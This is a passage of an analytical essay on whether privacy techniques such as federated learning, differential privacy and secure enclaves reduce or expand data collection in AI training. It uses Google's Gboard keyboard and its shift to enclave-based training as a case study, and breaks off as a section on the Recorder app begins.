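# Do Privacy-Enhancing Techniques in AI Training Reduce Data Collection or Expand It?

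## What privacy techniques in AI training protect, and how they could lead to more collection

Privacy-enhancing techniques let an organisation analyse data about people, or train a model on it, while limiting what anyone can find out about the individuals. Five of them matter most for training AI models. Federated learning trains a shared model on people's own devices, or inside separate institutions, so the raw records stay where they are. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server add up many contributions without seeing any single one. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a result. Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that should keep even the machine's operator from reading the data inside.

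Engineers mostly present these techniques as a way to expose less personal data when doing work that would otherwise need a large central store of it. Critics answer that in many cases nobody would have built that store, because the law, commercial caution or people's refusal would have kept the data out of reach, and that the techniques made the data available. The dispute is partly about engineering and partly about what would have happened without the techniques.

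### Keeping the data out of sight

When a company uses its customers' speech to improve its voice recognition, the recordings can be exposed in two ways. Someone can see them while the company is gathering and processing them, or someone can study the finished model and reconstruct the speech used to train it. The *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a guide that the UK science ministry's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote with the country's data protection regulator, calls protection against the first risk input privacy and protection against the second output privacy. A technique can be very good at providing one and do nothing for the other.

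Federated learning protects the inputs to training. In each round, the server sends the current model to a batch of phones. Each phone trains its copy on the speech stored there and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, known as an update. The server averages the updates into a new model for the next round. The company never holds the recordings, so thieves can't steal them from its servers.

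But an update is computed from the user's speech. *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), points to attacks in which a server extracts whole training examples from one user's update. *Request for Information (RFI) on Advancing Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a reply by four University of Toronto academics to a US government consultation (Austin, Lie and colleagues, 2022), traces this weakness to the design of federated learning. The technique provides confidentiality because the data stay on the device, but it does not provide privacy in the stricter sense, because the results of the computation can still reveal the data. People who take part in federated learning without added protections are therefore trusting the company that receives their updates, whether or not they know it.

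Secure aggregation removes much of the need for that trust. In a common design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each phone's update then looks like noise to the server, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together, leaving the true total. The server still gets that total, and with it the model. The total also hides a person's update only if it includes updates from many other real people. If a dishonest operator filled the group with fake phones whose updates it already knew, it could subtract those from the total to reveal the update from the one real participant.

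Using a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a form of raw data collection because a person's records go to someone else's machine, even though they are encrypted. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit gives the example of a messaging company that wants to tell users which of their contacts already have the app. The phone encrypts the address book and uploads it to the company's server, where only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave compares the names with the company's list and returns the matches. Before sending anything, the phone can require an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running inside the enclave. This process hides the contacts from the company and from anyone who has broken into the operating system. However, the user still has to trust the firm that made the enclave, and an undiscovered flaw in the chip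 would undo the protection.

The distinction between these approaches has recently become less clear. Google coined the term federated learning and first used it for systems in which phones did the training. In 2024 its researchers redefined the term around privacy principles, as they explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). Under the new definition, the people or organisations holding the data should control that data, which programs may use it, and how far those programs anonymise their results. The definition no longer depends on where the computing happens, so a company can say it uses federated learning even when encrypted data is sent to its servers.

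None of these methods protects outputs. Staab and colleagues observe that training on perfectly encrypted records produces the same model as training on unencrypted ones, so the model leaks just as much. The same reasoning applies to enclaves. An attacker with access to the model may be able to tell whether a given record was in the training set, infer attributes of people in it, or extract whole training examples.

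### Limiting what the result gives away

Removing names from data is the obvious way to protect privacy, but it has a poor record, because the data may still be traceable to a person. In 2018 the Australian state of Victoria released travel records from its public transport cards for a data contest, with random strings in place of card numbers. Austin and colleagues describe how researchers identified cardholders anyway. They first found their own cards by looking up trips they remembered, since two trips are usually enough to single out a card. The same method can identify the card of a colleague who once shared a bus home, and so reveal every other trip that colleague made. The researchers also found a state politician's card by matching its trips to the times of his tweets about catching trains.

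Totals can also reveal information about individuals. For example, someone might ask how many computer science professors at Toronto smoke, and then how many of those born outside Bulgaria smoke. If only one of the professors was born in Bulgaria, subtracting the second answer from the first shows whether that person smokes.

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, attaches the guarantee to the method of analysis and leaves the dataset as it is. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, sets the aim as limiting the extra risk a person takes on by joining a database. The analysis has to include some randomness, so that the same data can produce different results. Let M be such a randomised procedure. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one row, and for any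 set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, including one row of data doesn't make any result much more or less likely. Epsilon limits the size of that change. When epsilon is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so an epsilon of 0.1 allows the probability of any result to shift by about a tenth of its value. Delta is a small extra allowance, which developers normally keep tiny. Smaller values of epsilon and delta give stronger privacy protection.

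Randomized response, an old survey method, satisfies this definition. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people did something embarrassing last week. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person whose true answer is no says "yes" only if both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for "no" answers is also 3. So e^ε = 3, which means epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1, and delta is zero. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016), a set of lecture slides, includes this proof.

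The interviewer can still get the overall figure, even though no one's "yes" proves that they did the thing. If 300 people in 1,000 did it, on average 225 of them will say yes, along with 175 of the other 700, for a total of 400. Subtracting the 250 yeses that coins alone would produce leaves 150, and doubling that gives 300.

Three properties of the definition matter in practice. No later processing of the result can weaken the guarantee, but repeated questions can. If the same people answer the same question on ten days, with fresh coins each time, epsilon rises to about 11 and the permitted ratio rises from 3 to 59,049. For a group of k rows, the guarantee holds only at k times epsilon, so it matters what a row represents, which specialists call the unit of privacy. If each row is a person, the stated epsilon applies to that person, but if each row is one message, someone who contributed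 500 messages has a guarantee of only 500 times the stated epsilon.

The survey uses the local version of differential privacy, in which each person randomises their own answer before anyone collects it. In the central version, a trusted party collects the true answers and adds noise to the result. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, documentation from an open-source project, explains that the local version protects people even from the collector but is less accurate. In the survey, at an epsilon of ln 3, the error from the coin flips is typically about 27 people in an estimate for 1,000. A trusted party who counted the true answers and added the standard amount of noise would be off by a little over one. To match that precision as a share of the population, an interviewer using the local version would need to question roughly 450,000 people.

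To use synthetic data, a developer usually trains a generator on real records, then trains the final model on the generator's output or gives that output to others. Recipients never see the real records, but the developer has access to all of them. Staab and colleagues warn that a generator can memorise its source records, especially when it was trained on few of them. Synthetic data carry no formal privacy guarantee unless the developer trains the generator with differential privacy. A simulator that creates records from rules or geometry, without using personal records, would avoid these problems.

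### Data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a principle called data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. California and Brazil have their own versions of this principle.

Staab and colleagues count a machine-learning method as data minimisation if, at any stage from collection to the finished model, it leaves less information for someone who might gain access to the data. They then ask who that person might be. Federated learning reduces what the collector receives. Central differential privacy and ordinary synthetic data are applied after the collector has all the data, so they protect people from those who see the model or the released records, but not from the collector.

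The survey also finds that differential privacy can work against the principle. A differentially private model needs more data than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy, because it takes data from more people to outweigh the added noise. A developer who wants differential privacy without losing accuracy therefore has a reason to collect data from more people. Private training also works better when the developer drops irrelevant details from each record, which gives the developer some reason to collect less about each person. Staab and colleagues conclude that such techniques only partly meet the legal requirements.

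The legal text includes the word "purposes", which the technical definition lacks. A company can expose less data for each purpose while adding more purposes. The principle of purpose limitation, which limits an organisation's freedom to use data collected for one purpose for a different one, is meant to prevent this, but like minimisation it applies only to personal data.

### Four routes to more collection

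The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* ends a slide of open challenges with the question "Does differential privacy incentivize data collection?" *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) makes the fullest argument that it does, and that the other techniques do too. The three writers are computer scientists or policy scholars; one has deployed cryptographic systems of this kind, and another has written code for differential privacy libraries. They describe four ways a privacy technique can lead to more use of personal data, without claiming that the mathematics fails.

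One way these techniques could lead to more collection is through the law. Privacy statutes regulate personal data, and they reduce or remove their requirements once data no longer identify anyone. This gives companies a reason to design systems that, on paper, never handle personal data. In federated learning, the user's phone does the processing, and Yew and colleagues discuss legal scholar Michael Veale's concern that users might then count as the responsible parties under the GDPR. With computation on encrypted data, it can appear that nobody handled the data at all. Regulators may not accept these interpretations.

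Privacy techniques may also make people more willing to share their data. Dwork presented this as a benefit, arguing that a guarantee limiting the risk of joining a database encourages people to join, and that society gains from the better statistics. Yew and colleagues worry about the same effect when people feel more protected than they are. They cite research suggesting that people become more willing to allow the use of their data when they associate a privacy tool with public-interest bodies, regardless of how much the tool protects them. A participant in another study they cite was not reassured: "If you're using my data, then there's no privacy."

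Privacy techniques can also open up data that nobody could use before. Critics and supporters agree on this, but they dispute whether it is good, and for whom. Yew and colleagues, who are critical, write of value drawn from "previously untouched crevices of data". On the supporters' side, Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, raised the prospect of making confidential data widely available for analysis without clean rooms, ethics boards or data usage agreements. The British unit lists organisations' ability to draw value from "previously inaccessible data sources" among the long-term benefits. Austin and colleagues urge regulators to ask what new forms of analysis differential privacy can make possible.

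The fourth route is combining data held by separate organisations. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two organisations find the people who appear in both their lists without showing each other the lists. They can then match an advertiser's record of who saw an advertisement with a shop's record of who bought the product, as happened when Google struck a deal for Mastercard's data in 2018. Firms used to hold back because they risked exposing their customers and handing a valuable asset to another company, and the cryptography removes both risks.

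van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025), in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*, add a point about attention. They distinguish how a developer trains a model, how people query it, which technique protects it and what the project is for, and they accuse the large technology companies of working hard on everything except the last. Techniques with an objective-looking number attached can then "whitewash" a project that deserves harder questions. Their case is weaker where they play down leaks. They hold that medical records are very unlikely to lead back to patients in practice, for want of a public database to match them with. Yet the best-known re-identification of all, which Dwork recounts, picked out the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts with the help of the voter roll.

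Both critiques rest on examples and incentives, and neither measures whether a company collected more data than it otherwise would have. They show that privacy techniques could lead to more collection, but whether they did has to be checked case by case. Yew and colleagues also describe uses they approve of, such as a Boston project that has computed pay gaps by race and gender from employers' encrypted wage figures since 2013. In that project, everyone knew beforehand which data would go in and what the analysts would compute, and the employers chose to contribute.

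### When the guarantee holds and the harm remains

Yew and colleagues assume throughout that the techniques work as intended. Their argument doesn't depend on the techniques failing, because differential privacy can work as intended and still let someone learn about an individual, as Dwork had already pointed out about her own invention. In her example, a database gives the average heights of various groups, and an acquaintance knows only that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The acquaintance can use the database to work out Turing's height, even if Turing isn't in it. Differential privacy compares what happens with and without a person's row, and the database reveals the height in both cases.

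Her other example is an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover an applicant. If the database is differentially private, adding the applicant's record will hardly change her chances of being covered. But if the insurer learns from the database that people in her line of work claim twice as often, her chances will change whether or not her record is included.

Machine learning works largely by this kind of inference. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model placed the writer of an anonymous passage in Melbourne because the passage mentioned a "hook turn", a local manoeuvre at junctions. They add that privacy and usefulness need not conflict here. Noise that stops a model from memorising individuals can help it learn the general patterns it needs to make good guesses about strangers.

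Austin and colleagues would call this success. A differentially private study can show that a gene is associated with a disease without revealing whether a given volunteer has it, which is the reason to run the study. The disagreement is about which harm matters. People who fear that a stranger will read their messages have good reason to welcome the techniques, but none of the five does much for people who fear what a company will do with what it learns about people like them. Those people need limits on purpose and use.

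### Compared with what?

Defenders of these techniques start by comparing them with collecting data centrally. Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a paper addressed to governments, describes a project to detect payment fraud with Swift, the network that carries messages between banks. Federated learning trains the fraud model inside each bank, so the banks do not have to pool their sensitive records. If the realistic alternative is a central log, the benefit is clear. The British unit explicitly compares federated learning with training an equivalent model on data held in one place. By that comparison, federated learning avoids duplicate copies, leaves each owner in control of its data and means that a single breach no longer exposes everything.

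Google also warns against "privacy washing" and writes that the techniques should not be a "blank check" for uses that are wrong on other grounds. In the same paper, Google asks governments to give legal benefits to companies that meet set criteria and document their choices. The law would exempt some data from certain requests that people can make about their own records, presume that companies may keep the data longer, and count the techniques in a company's favour when regulators set fines. These benefits are close to the legal advantages that Yew and colleagues fear, though Google would attach conditions to them.

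Much of this defence switches between two baselines. When the British unit discusses breaches, it compares federated learning with a central database holding all the data. When it discusses the value of data, the baseline is a world in which privacy worries stop owners from making money from some data, and federated learning lets them do so. ITIF's *What Are Privacy Enhancing Technologies?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says that the techniques reduce privacy risks and also that they open up data that regulation and commercial secrecy keep siloed. Its main example is MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies trained a shared model without showing one another their data. Those companies guard such data as trade secrets, so without these techniques they would probably not have trained a shared model at all.

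A claim that a privacy technique reduced data collection should state its baseline. The two relevant baselines are using the same data for the same purpose but collecting it in the ordinary way, and not using the data at all. Either comparison should cover what data the developer could learn from before and after adopting the technique, what leaves the person's control, and which harms decrease and which remain.

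The same software could reduce the voice recognition company's data collection or expand it, depending on what the company did before. If it used to upload recordings and switches to federated learning with secure aggregation, it still learns from the same speech, but phones send masked updates instead of recordings. This greatly reduces the risk that an employee listens in or a thief steals the archive, though the model can infer as much about speakers as before. If the company had never collected customers' speech because its lawyers would not allow uploads, adopting the same system lets it learn from everything people say to their phones. Phones now send data where they sent none, and the change reduces no existing harm. People also face a small new risk that the model will reveal information about them, along with whatever the company does with a better model.

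If the company used to upload recordings and then stopped, that history settles which story is true. If it only says that it would have uploaded them, its claim is much weaker, because customers, lawyers or regulators might have prevented it and the company has an interest in being believed.

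## Google's keyboard: federated learning on what people type

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, comes preinstalled on many Android phones and had passed five billion downloads by 2022. Small language models on the phone suggest the next word, complete sentences and work out which word a swipe stands for. People write to friends differently from how they write web pages, so these models do best when they learn from real typing, as Google's engineers observed in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019). Because that typing includes private messages, emails and searches, Google trained the models on the phones themselves. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) call this the largest known use of differential privacy that covers everything a user contributes.

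### From clicked suggestions to typed text

Google started with the search queries that its Gboard keyboard suggested, in a trial that McMahan and Ramage described in *Federated Learning* (2017). The phone recorded the context of each suggestion and whether the person clicked it, then trained on that record. The two engineers hoped to expand to "what you actually type on your phone", and within two years Google had done so. According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), a next-word model trained on phones outperformed one trained on data Google had gathered on its servers. Another project, described in *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), found words that people often typed but the keyboard's dictionary lacked.

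So Google already had some typing data before federated learning, and had trained a model on it. Gboard also has a separate setting for sharing usage statistics, which sends Google snippets of what the user types, according to the consumer how-to site Guiding Tech. Federated learning let Google also train on text stored on phones whose owners had never shared a snippet. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, who built the system, recommended the method in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) for data that is "undesirable or infeasible to transmit to servers", as most private messages are.

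The finished model can still memorise what people type, even if the text stays on their phones. A model trained often enough on someone's phone number might suggest it to a stranger. In 2020, when training its Spanish model for Spain, Google began to limit each phone's contribution and mask it with random noise. Tests ruled out some kinds of memorisation, but the engineers could not state a meaningful formal guarantee, because the usual proof requires the server to choose phones uniformly at random and the server does not control when phones connect. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes an algorithm that avoids this problem because it needs no random selection, called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader).

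### One round of training

A phone checks in with the server only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi. Each model has its own population of phones, defined by language and country, and the server picks a group from those available. In 2019 a group was typically a few hundred phones, but for the language models described below it was 6,500. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* gives figures for a Japanese model that Google trained over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. Phones were more likely to be chosen if they were available often, or at times when few others were.

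Each chosen phone trains the current model on a local cache of what its owner has typed, making the model more likely to suggest the word the owner typed next. The resulting update is a list of several million numbers.

The phone then clips the update. It computes the length of the list (the square root of the sum of the squares), and if that exceeds a fixed limit C, it shrinks every number in proportion until the length equals C. Someone who types the same phrase a thousand times can't move the model any further than that. C is hard to choose because the server scales its noise to C. The model learns little if C is so high that the noise overwhelms the updates, but a low C cuts away what the phones learned. An automatic method for setting the limit settled at about 5 for the British English model, but the German model made no progress in its first thousand rounds with the same method.

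Next the phone sends its clipped update to the server. Google used secure aggregation for only two of the twenty models described below. For the others, the server received each update and immediately averaged it with the rest.

Finally the server adds noise. If it drew fresh noise in every round, the noise would accumulate, because the finished model is the sum of all the updates. After 2,000 rounds it would be about 45 times as large as the noise from one round (45 is roughly the square root of 2,000). DP-FTRL makes much of the noise cancel. McMahan and Thakurta explain that training depends mainly on the accuracy of the running total, not of each step, so the server can attach its noise to blocks of rounds. To find the total after seven rounds, it adds noisy totals for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the result contains three draws of noise instead of seven.

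Each update now appears in several blocks, so each block needs more noise to hide it. Over 2,000 rounds there are 11 block sizes, so for a phone that takes part once, the noise in each block must be √11 times the one-round figure. Any running total uses at most ten blocks, so its noise is at most √110, or about 10, times the one-round figure. Adding fresh noise each round would make it about 45 times that figure for the same guarantee.

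A timer on each phone also makes it wait a set time after contributing to a model before it can contribute to that model again. The wait was 24 hours for the first Spanish model and up to 144 hours for later ones. Longer waits leave more rounds between a phone's contributions, but the number of phones limits that gap. With about 4.2 million phones in Spain and 6,500 in each round, the smallest gap could be at most 647 rounds, which would require every phone to take part in strict rotation. Google observed a smallest gap of 313 rounds with the 24-hour timer and 526 with the 144-hour one.

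### Guarantees for twenty models

Google's Spanish next-word model of February 2022 was, as far as the company knew, the first neural network in a product to be trained directly on users' data and announced with a formal privacy guarantee. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days. The guarantee was an epsilon of 8.9 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, and it applied to each phone and everything in its training cache. Read literally, this is weak, because adding or removing one phone could make some outcomes about 7,300 times (e^8.9) more or less likely. But this is a worst-case bound, and Xu and Zhang cite research suggesting that real models leak less than their bounds allow. They consider an epsilon of 10 reasonable and 1 strong.

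Google's engineers mostly use another scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which expresses the privacy guarantee as a single number, rho. A smaller rho again means stronger privacy. The first Spanish model had a rho of 0.81.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then reported results for twenty models. Thirteen suggest the next word, and seven rank candidates for the word a person is still typing. All used a target of 6,500 phones a round and noise with a standard deviation of seven times C. A selection of the next-word models shows how much the guarantees varied.

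| Next-word model | Estimated phones (millions) | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English, UK | 2.38 | 980 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |

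Larger populations generally got stronger guarantees, although the Indian model shows that other settings also matter. People in Portugal had the weakest protection in the set because there were fewer of them to share the training. Each rho covers only one training run. A phone in Germany could contribute to both the next-word model, with a rho of 0.48, and the ranking model, with a rho of 0.89. Rho values add up, so the phone's combined rho would be 1.37, not counting any new versions Google trained.

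The engineers measured the effect on typing by giving the new models to some users and comparing them with users who still had the old ones. In five European markets, the new neural networks replaced simpler models that predict from counts of short word sequences. People there picked the suggested words 3% to 8% more often, and the predictions matched what they finally typed 8% to 12% more often. Those gains come from the neural network as much as from the data. The US, Brazil, India and Mexico provide a cleaner test of differential privacy's effect, because the old models there were neural networks trained without it. In those countries, the rate at which people picked suggestions rose or fell by less than 0.5%. The seven ranking models, with epsilons from 5.13 to 9.56, reduced the share of words people went back to change by 0.7% to 2% and raised typing speed by 0.3% to 0.8%.

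By February 2024 Google had more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, and it required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model trained on user data. The models' epsilons ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at the same delta, so some had weaker privacy guarantees than the first Spanish model.

Part of the improvement came from reducing the training done on phones. Google first trained each model on C4, a public collection of text from web pages, and then on what people typed. This saved about 1,000 rounds of federated training for the same quality and noise. Text written by a large language model to resemble phone messages can serve the same purpose, and Xu and Zhang wrote that such models had led them to rethink how they use public information in private training. Neither kind of text is free of personal data, since people wrote the web pages and large language models learned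 from what people wrote. Gboard's guarantee covers only the data on the phones.

### Why noise rewards scale

The pattern in the table follows from how differential privacy works, as a simple count shows. Suppose a trusted party wants to publish the proportion of n people who have some trait, with an epsilon (ε) of 1. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve, with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people, regardless of n. As a proportion, the noise is 1.4/n, so keeping it to 0.001 takes about 1,400 people.

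In the local version, the most accurate scheme at an epsilon of 1 resembles the coin-flip survey. People give their true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If the trait is rare, nearly everyone's true answer is no, but about 27% say yes anyway. The number of false yeses varies from one survey to the next by about √(n × 0.73 × 0.27), or 0.44√n. Correcting for the false answers means dividing by 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the noise in the estimated proportion is about 0.96/√n. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 920,000 people.

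Halving the noise takes twice as many people in the central version and four times as many in the local version. A larger group also allows a stronger privacy guarantee with the same accuracy. Reducing epsilon from 1 to 0.1 this way takes about 14,000 people in the central version and about 100 million in the local version.

Gboard uses the central version, with updates in place of yes-or-no answers. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones a round and noise of 0.54C against training with 6,500 phones and noise of 7C. Divided among the phones, the noise was about 0.001C in both cases, and the finished models performed about equally well on several language tasks. But in the larger group, each person's contribution was masked by 13 times as much noise. Some of that privacy gain is lost because training returns to each phone sooner when the groups are larger, so a large population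 matters too.

Differential privacy therefore gives developers a technical reason to enlist more people, and Google has done so. To bring epsilon just below 1 for Portuguese in Brazil, it increased the number of phones in each training round to more than 12,000 and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. For Spanish in Latin America, it used a similar setting and combined users from several countries into one population.

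A developer who wants a small epsilon has an incentive to recruit more people rather than take more from each one, because each phone should contribute rarely, as the timer ensures. Developers can also lower epsilon without recruiting more people. For Spain, Google cut it from 5.37 to 3.42 by changing only how the noise cancels between rounds, without adding phones to each round.

The need for many participants gives a company a reason not to ask permission first. Training the US English model took at least 8.8 million contributions from about 15 million phones, or roughly 0.6 per phone. If Google had asked everyone and one person in ten had agreed, the same training would have needed about six contributions from each person who agreed. Those people would have had a weaker privacy guarantee or a worse keyboard.

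### What an update can reveal

All this protects people from whoever sees the finished model, but not necessarily from someone who sees the updates. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it on sets of 16 to 256 short sentences from a collection of text messages. They then acted as a server that can see one phone's update.

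Suliman and Leith could list the words a person had typed simply by subtracting the original model from the updated one. The model's last layer has a parameter for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training makes the typed words more likely and the others less likely, which moves their parameters in opposite directions. In their example, "learning online is not so private", all six words stood out. To find the order, they had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words and kept the ones whose probability had risen most since the original model. Word recovery stayed accurate even with 256 sentences, and they could reconstruct many of the sentences closely. Adding noise on each phone stopped the attack only at levels that badly degraded the model.

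Suliman and Leith also noted that Gboard was not then using secure aggregation, which McMahan and Ramage had expected in 2017 to deploy "in the near future." Google first combined it with DP-FTRL for a language model in June 2023. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) explain in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Google had prioritized protecting the finished models because far more people can attack them. It relied on internal rules to protect individual updates. Its servers did not log them, staff could not open them, and the service discarded internet addresses before adding the updates together. These safeguards help, but users had no way to check what ran on Google's servers. Suliman and Leith doubt that secure aggregation would remove the need for trust, because the company that runs the server also runs the system that verifies the phones taking part.

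*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer attack that works on combined updates and that an ordinary participant can carry out. Every participant receives the shared model before and after a round, so the attacker can work out the average change and subtract its own contribution to get the average of everyone else's. From this it identifies which words or pieces of words occurred, builds candidate sentences, and checks whether the change each candidate would cause is present in the average. When a sentence passes, the attacker subtracts its effect, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

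In a test with four participants who each had 32 sentences from film reviews, the attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and repeated subtraction raised that to 100. In larger combinations of participants and sentences, the best exact recovery rate was 80.2%, where earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly. Clipping did not prevent exact recovery. Noise cut it to zero at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tried, although that measure does not show whether fragments could still be recovered.

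The attack also recovered less as the combined text grew. The 80.2% came from combinations with up to four times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model's hidden dimension, the size of its internal representation of each token. If each of 6,500 phones running Gboard contributed a single four-word sentence, a round would combine 26,000 words in a model with 670 hidden units, nearly 40 times as many. The attack was also built for a type of transformer, whereas Gboard's 2023 models were recurrent, an older design. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi (2025) urges researchers to distinguish test settings like these from real deployments. The finding is more alarming for a few hospitals or banks that fine-tune a shared language model and treat averaging as sufficient protection.

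The two attack papers' findings on noise are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Noise that would ruin a single phone's update barely affects the average of thousands of updates. But the server can add noise to the total only after receiving the updates, so phones still need secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the server.

### On by default

Gboard learns from what people type without asking them first. According to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, federated learning is "turned on by default", and users have to switch off "Improve for everyone" in the keyboard's privacy settings to stop it. Google does ask people before they donate voice recordings, which are usually no longer than 15 seconds. It may keep these recordings for up to 18 months and let human reviewers listen to them. Google may still learn from the on-device data of people who don't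 donate, according to the same page.

This is defensible, since an update mixed with thousands of others exposes far less than a recording that a reviewer can play. But a person who has declined to share their voice still contributes to the speech models unless they find and turn off a separate setting. Yew and colleagues warned that better protection against exposure can make it easier to use data without asking.

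Federated learning is plainly an improvement on gathering the same typing on a server, because it creates no central archive of messages. Since 2022, a growing number of the models have also had limits on what they can memorise. The comparison is fair for text that Google already collected. It would show a reduction in collection if federated learning had replaced the older practice of sharing snippets, but Guiding Tech's instructions list a switch for each.

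Without federated learning, Google probably would not have trained on most of what people type. Uploading private messages from hundreds of millions of phones by default would have been hard to defend to users or regulators, and Google's engineers promoted the method for data that could not sensibly be sent to a server. Compared with not training on this data, federated learning expanded what Google learns from, added a small risk for each person, and made the keyboard slightly faster to use.

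In October 2026 Google announced, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, that it had begun training Gboard models in secure enclaves on its servers. Phones now upload the training data itself in encrypted form. The Japanese model drew on uploads from 17.8 million phones, twice as many as before. An English model reached a rho of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one in use; a lower rho means a stronger privacy guarantee. Users are included by default, though they can still opt out.

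## Google's move from phones to secure enclaves

Google tried enclaves on a simpler task, finding new words, before using them to train Gboard's models. The keyboard has to keep up with new words in more than 900 languages without revealing private words that only a few people use. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes Google's old and new ways of finding new words.

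In the old method, each phone added noise to its report before sending it, like the respondents in the coin-flip survey. The search took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. The epsilon was 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. That is weak protection, because a report could be about 22,000 times more likely if the phone's owner had typed one word than if they had typed another.

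In the new method, which Google calls confidential federated analytics, phones encrypt and upload the words. Software in a secure enclave counts them and adds noise to the totals. Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words this way in two days. The epsilon is now ln 3 per device per week, the same as in the coin-flip survey.

The new guarantee is much stronger in theory, but it protects people from Google only as long as the enclave keeps Google out, whereas the old, weak guarantee held no matter what Google did with the reports.

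### What the phone checks before it uploads

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The phone first downloads a query and an access policy. The query specifies the data to prepare, and the policy specifies which programs may process the upload, how much noise they must add and how many times they may use the data. The phone also gets an attestation report from the program that holds the encryption keys. This program runs in its own enclave, and Google first called it the ledger and now calls it the key management service.

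The phone checks the report and the policy. It also confirms that a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software. Nobody can alter this log without being detected, so Google can't show one policy to most phones and a looser one to a few selected phones. The phone then encrypts its data and uploads it.

When a program later requests access to the upload, the key service checks that program's attestation against the policy attached to the data and releases the key only if they match. Results stay encrypted as they pass from one program to the next. In the word search, the last program adds noise, drops every word whose count is below a threshold, and releases the remaining list to Google's analysts.

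The key service also records how often programs have used each upload, because repeated queries would weaken the guarantee. It stores this record with the keys, so if Google restarted the service to wipe the record, it would also destroy the keys and make the uploads unreadable.

The design also protects against fake phones, which can defeat secure aggregation when it is used alone. The enclave adds enough noise to hide one person's data even if an operator has faked everyone else's.

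### Does an encrypted upload count as collection?

Google introduced federated analytics in 2020 with a post titled "Collaborative Data Science without Data Collection". At that time the raw data stayed on the phone, which sent only a short message computed for one purpose. Enclaves allow Google to upload much more. Its Recorder app now uploads whole transcripts, which is data collection even though they are encrypted.

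Google's newer definition of federated learning emphasizes control over data more than the data's location. This change is partly justified, because Suliman and Leith showed that ordinary updates could reveal typed words to Google's servers, and nobody outside the company could check those servers. With an enclave, outsiders can inspect the server's software.

But uploading creates a stored copy. Phones send data when convenient and Google processes it later, which its engineers consider an advantage. Each encryption key has an expiry date, after which the key service erases it. However, an enclave has no trustworthy clock, so it relies on the surrounding system for the time. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that outsiders can't verify the deletion deadline.

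The enclave system can therefore hold far more about each person than an ordinary update contained, but it exposes none of that information unless the hardware or software fails.

### A language model that reads recordings

Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones, transcribes speech, labels the speakers and writes summaries. Its developers wanted to know what people use it for. Ordinary usage counts can show how many recordings people make, but distinguishing a business meeting from a reminder requires reading the transcript.

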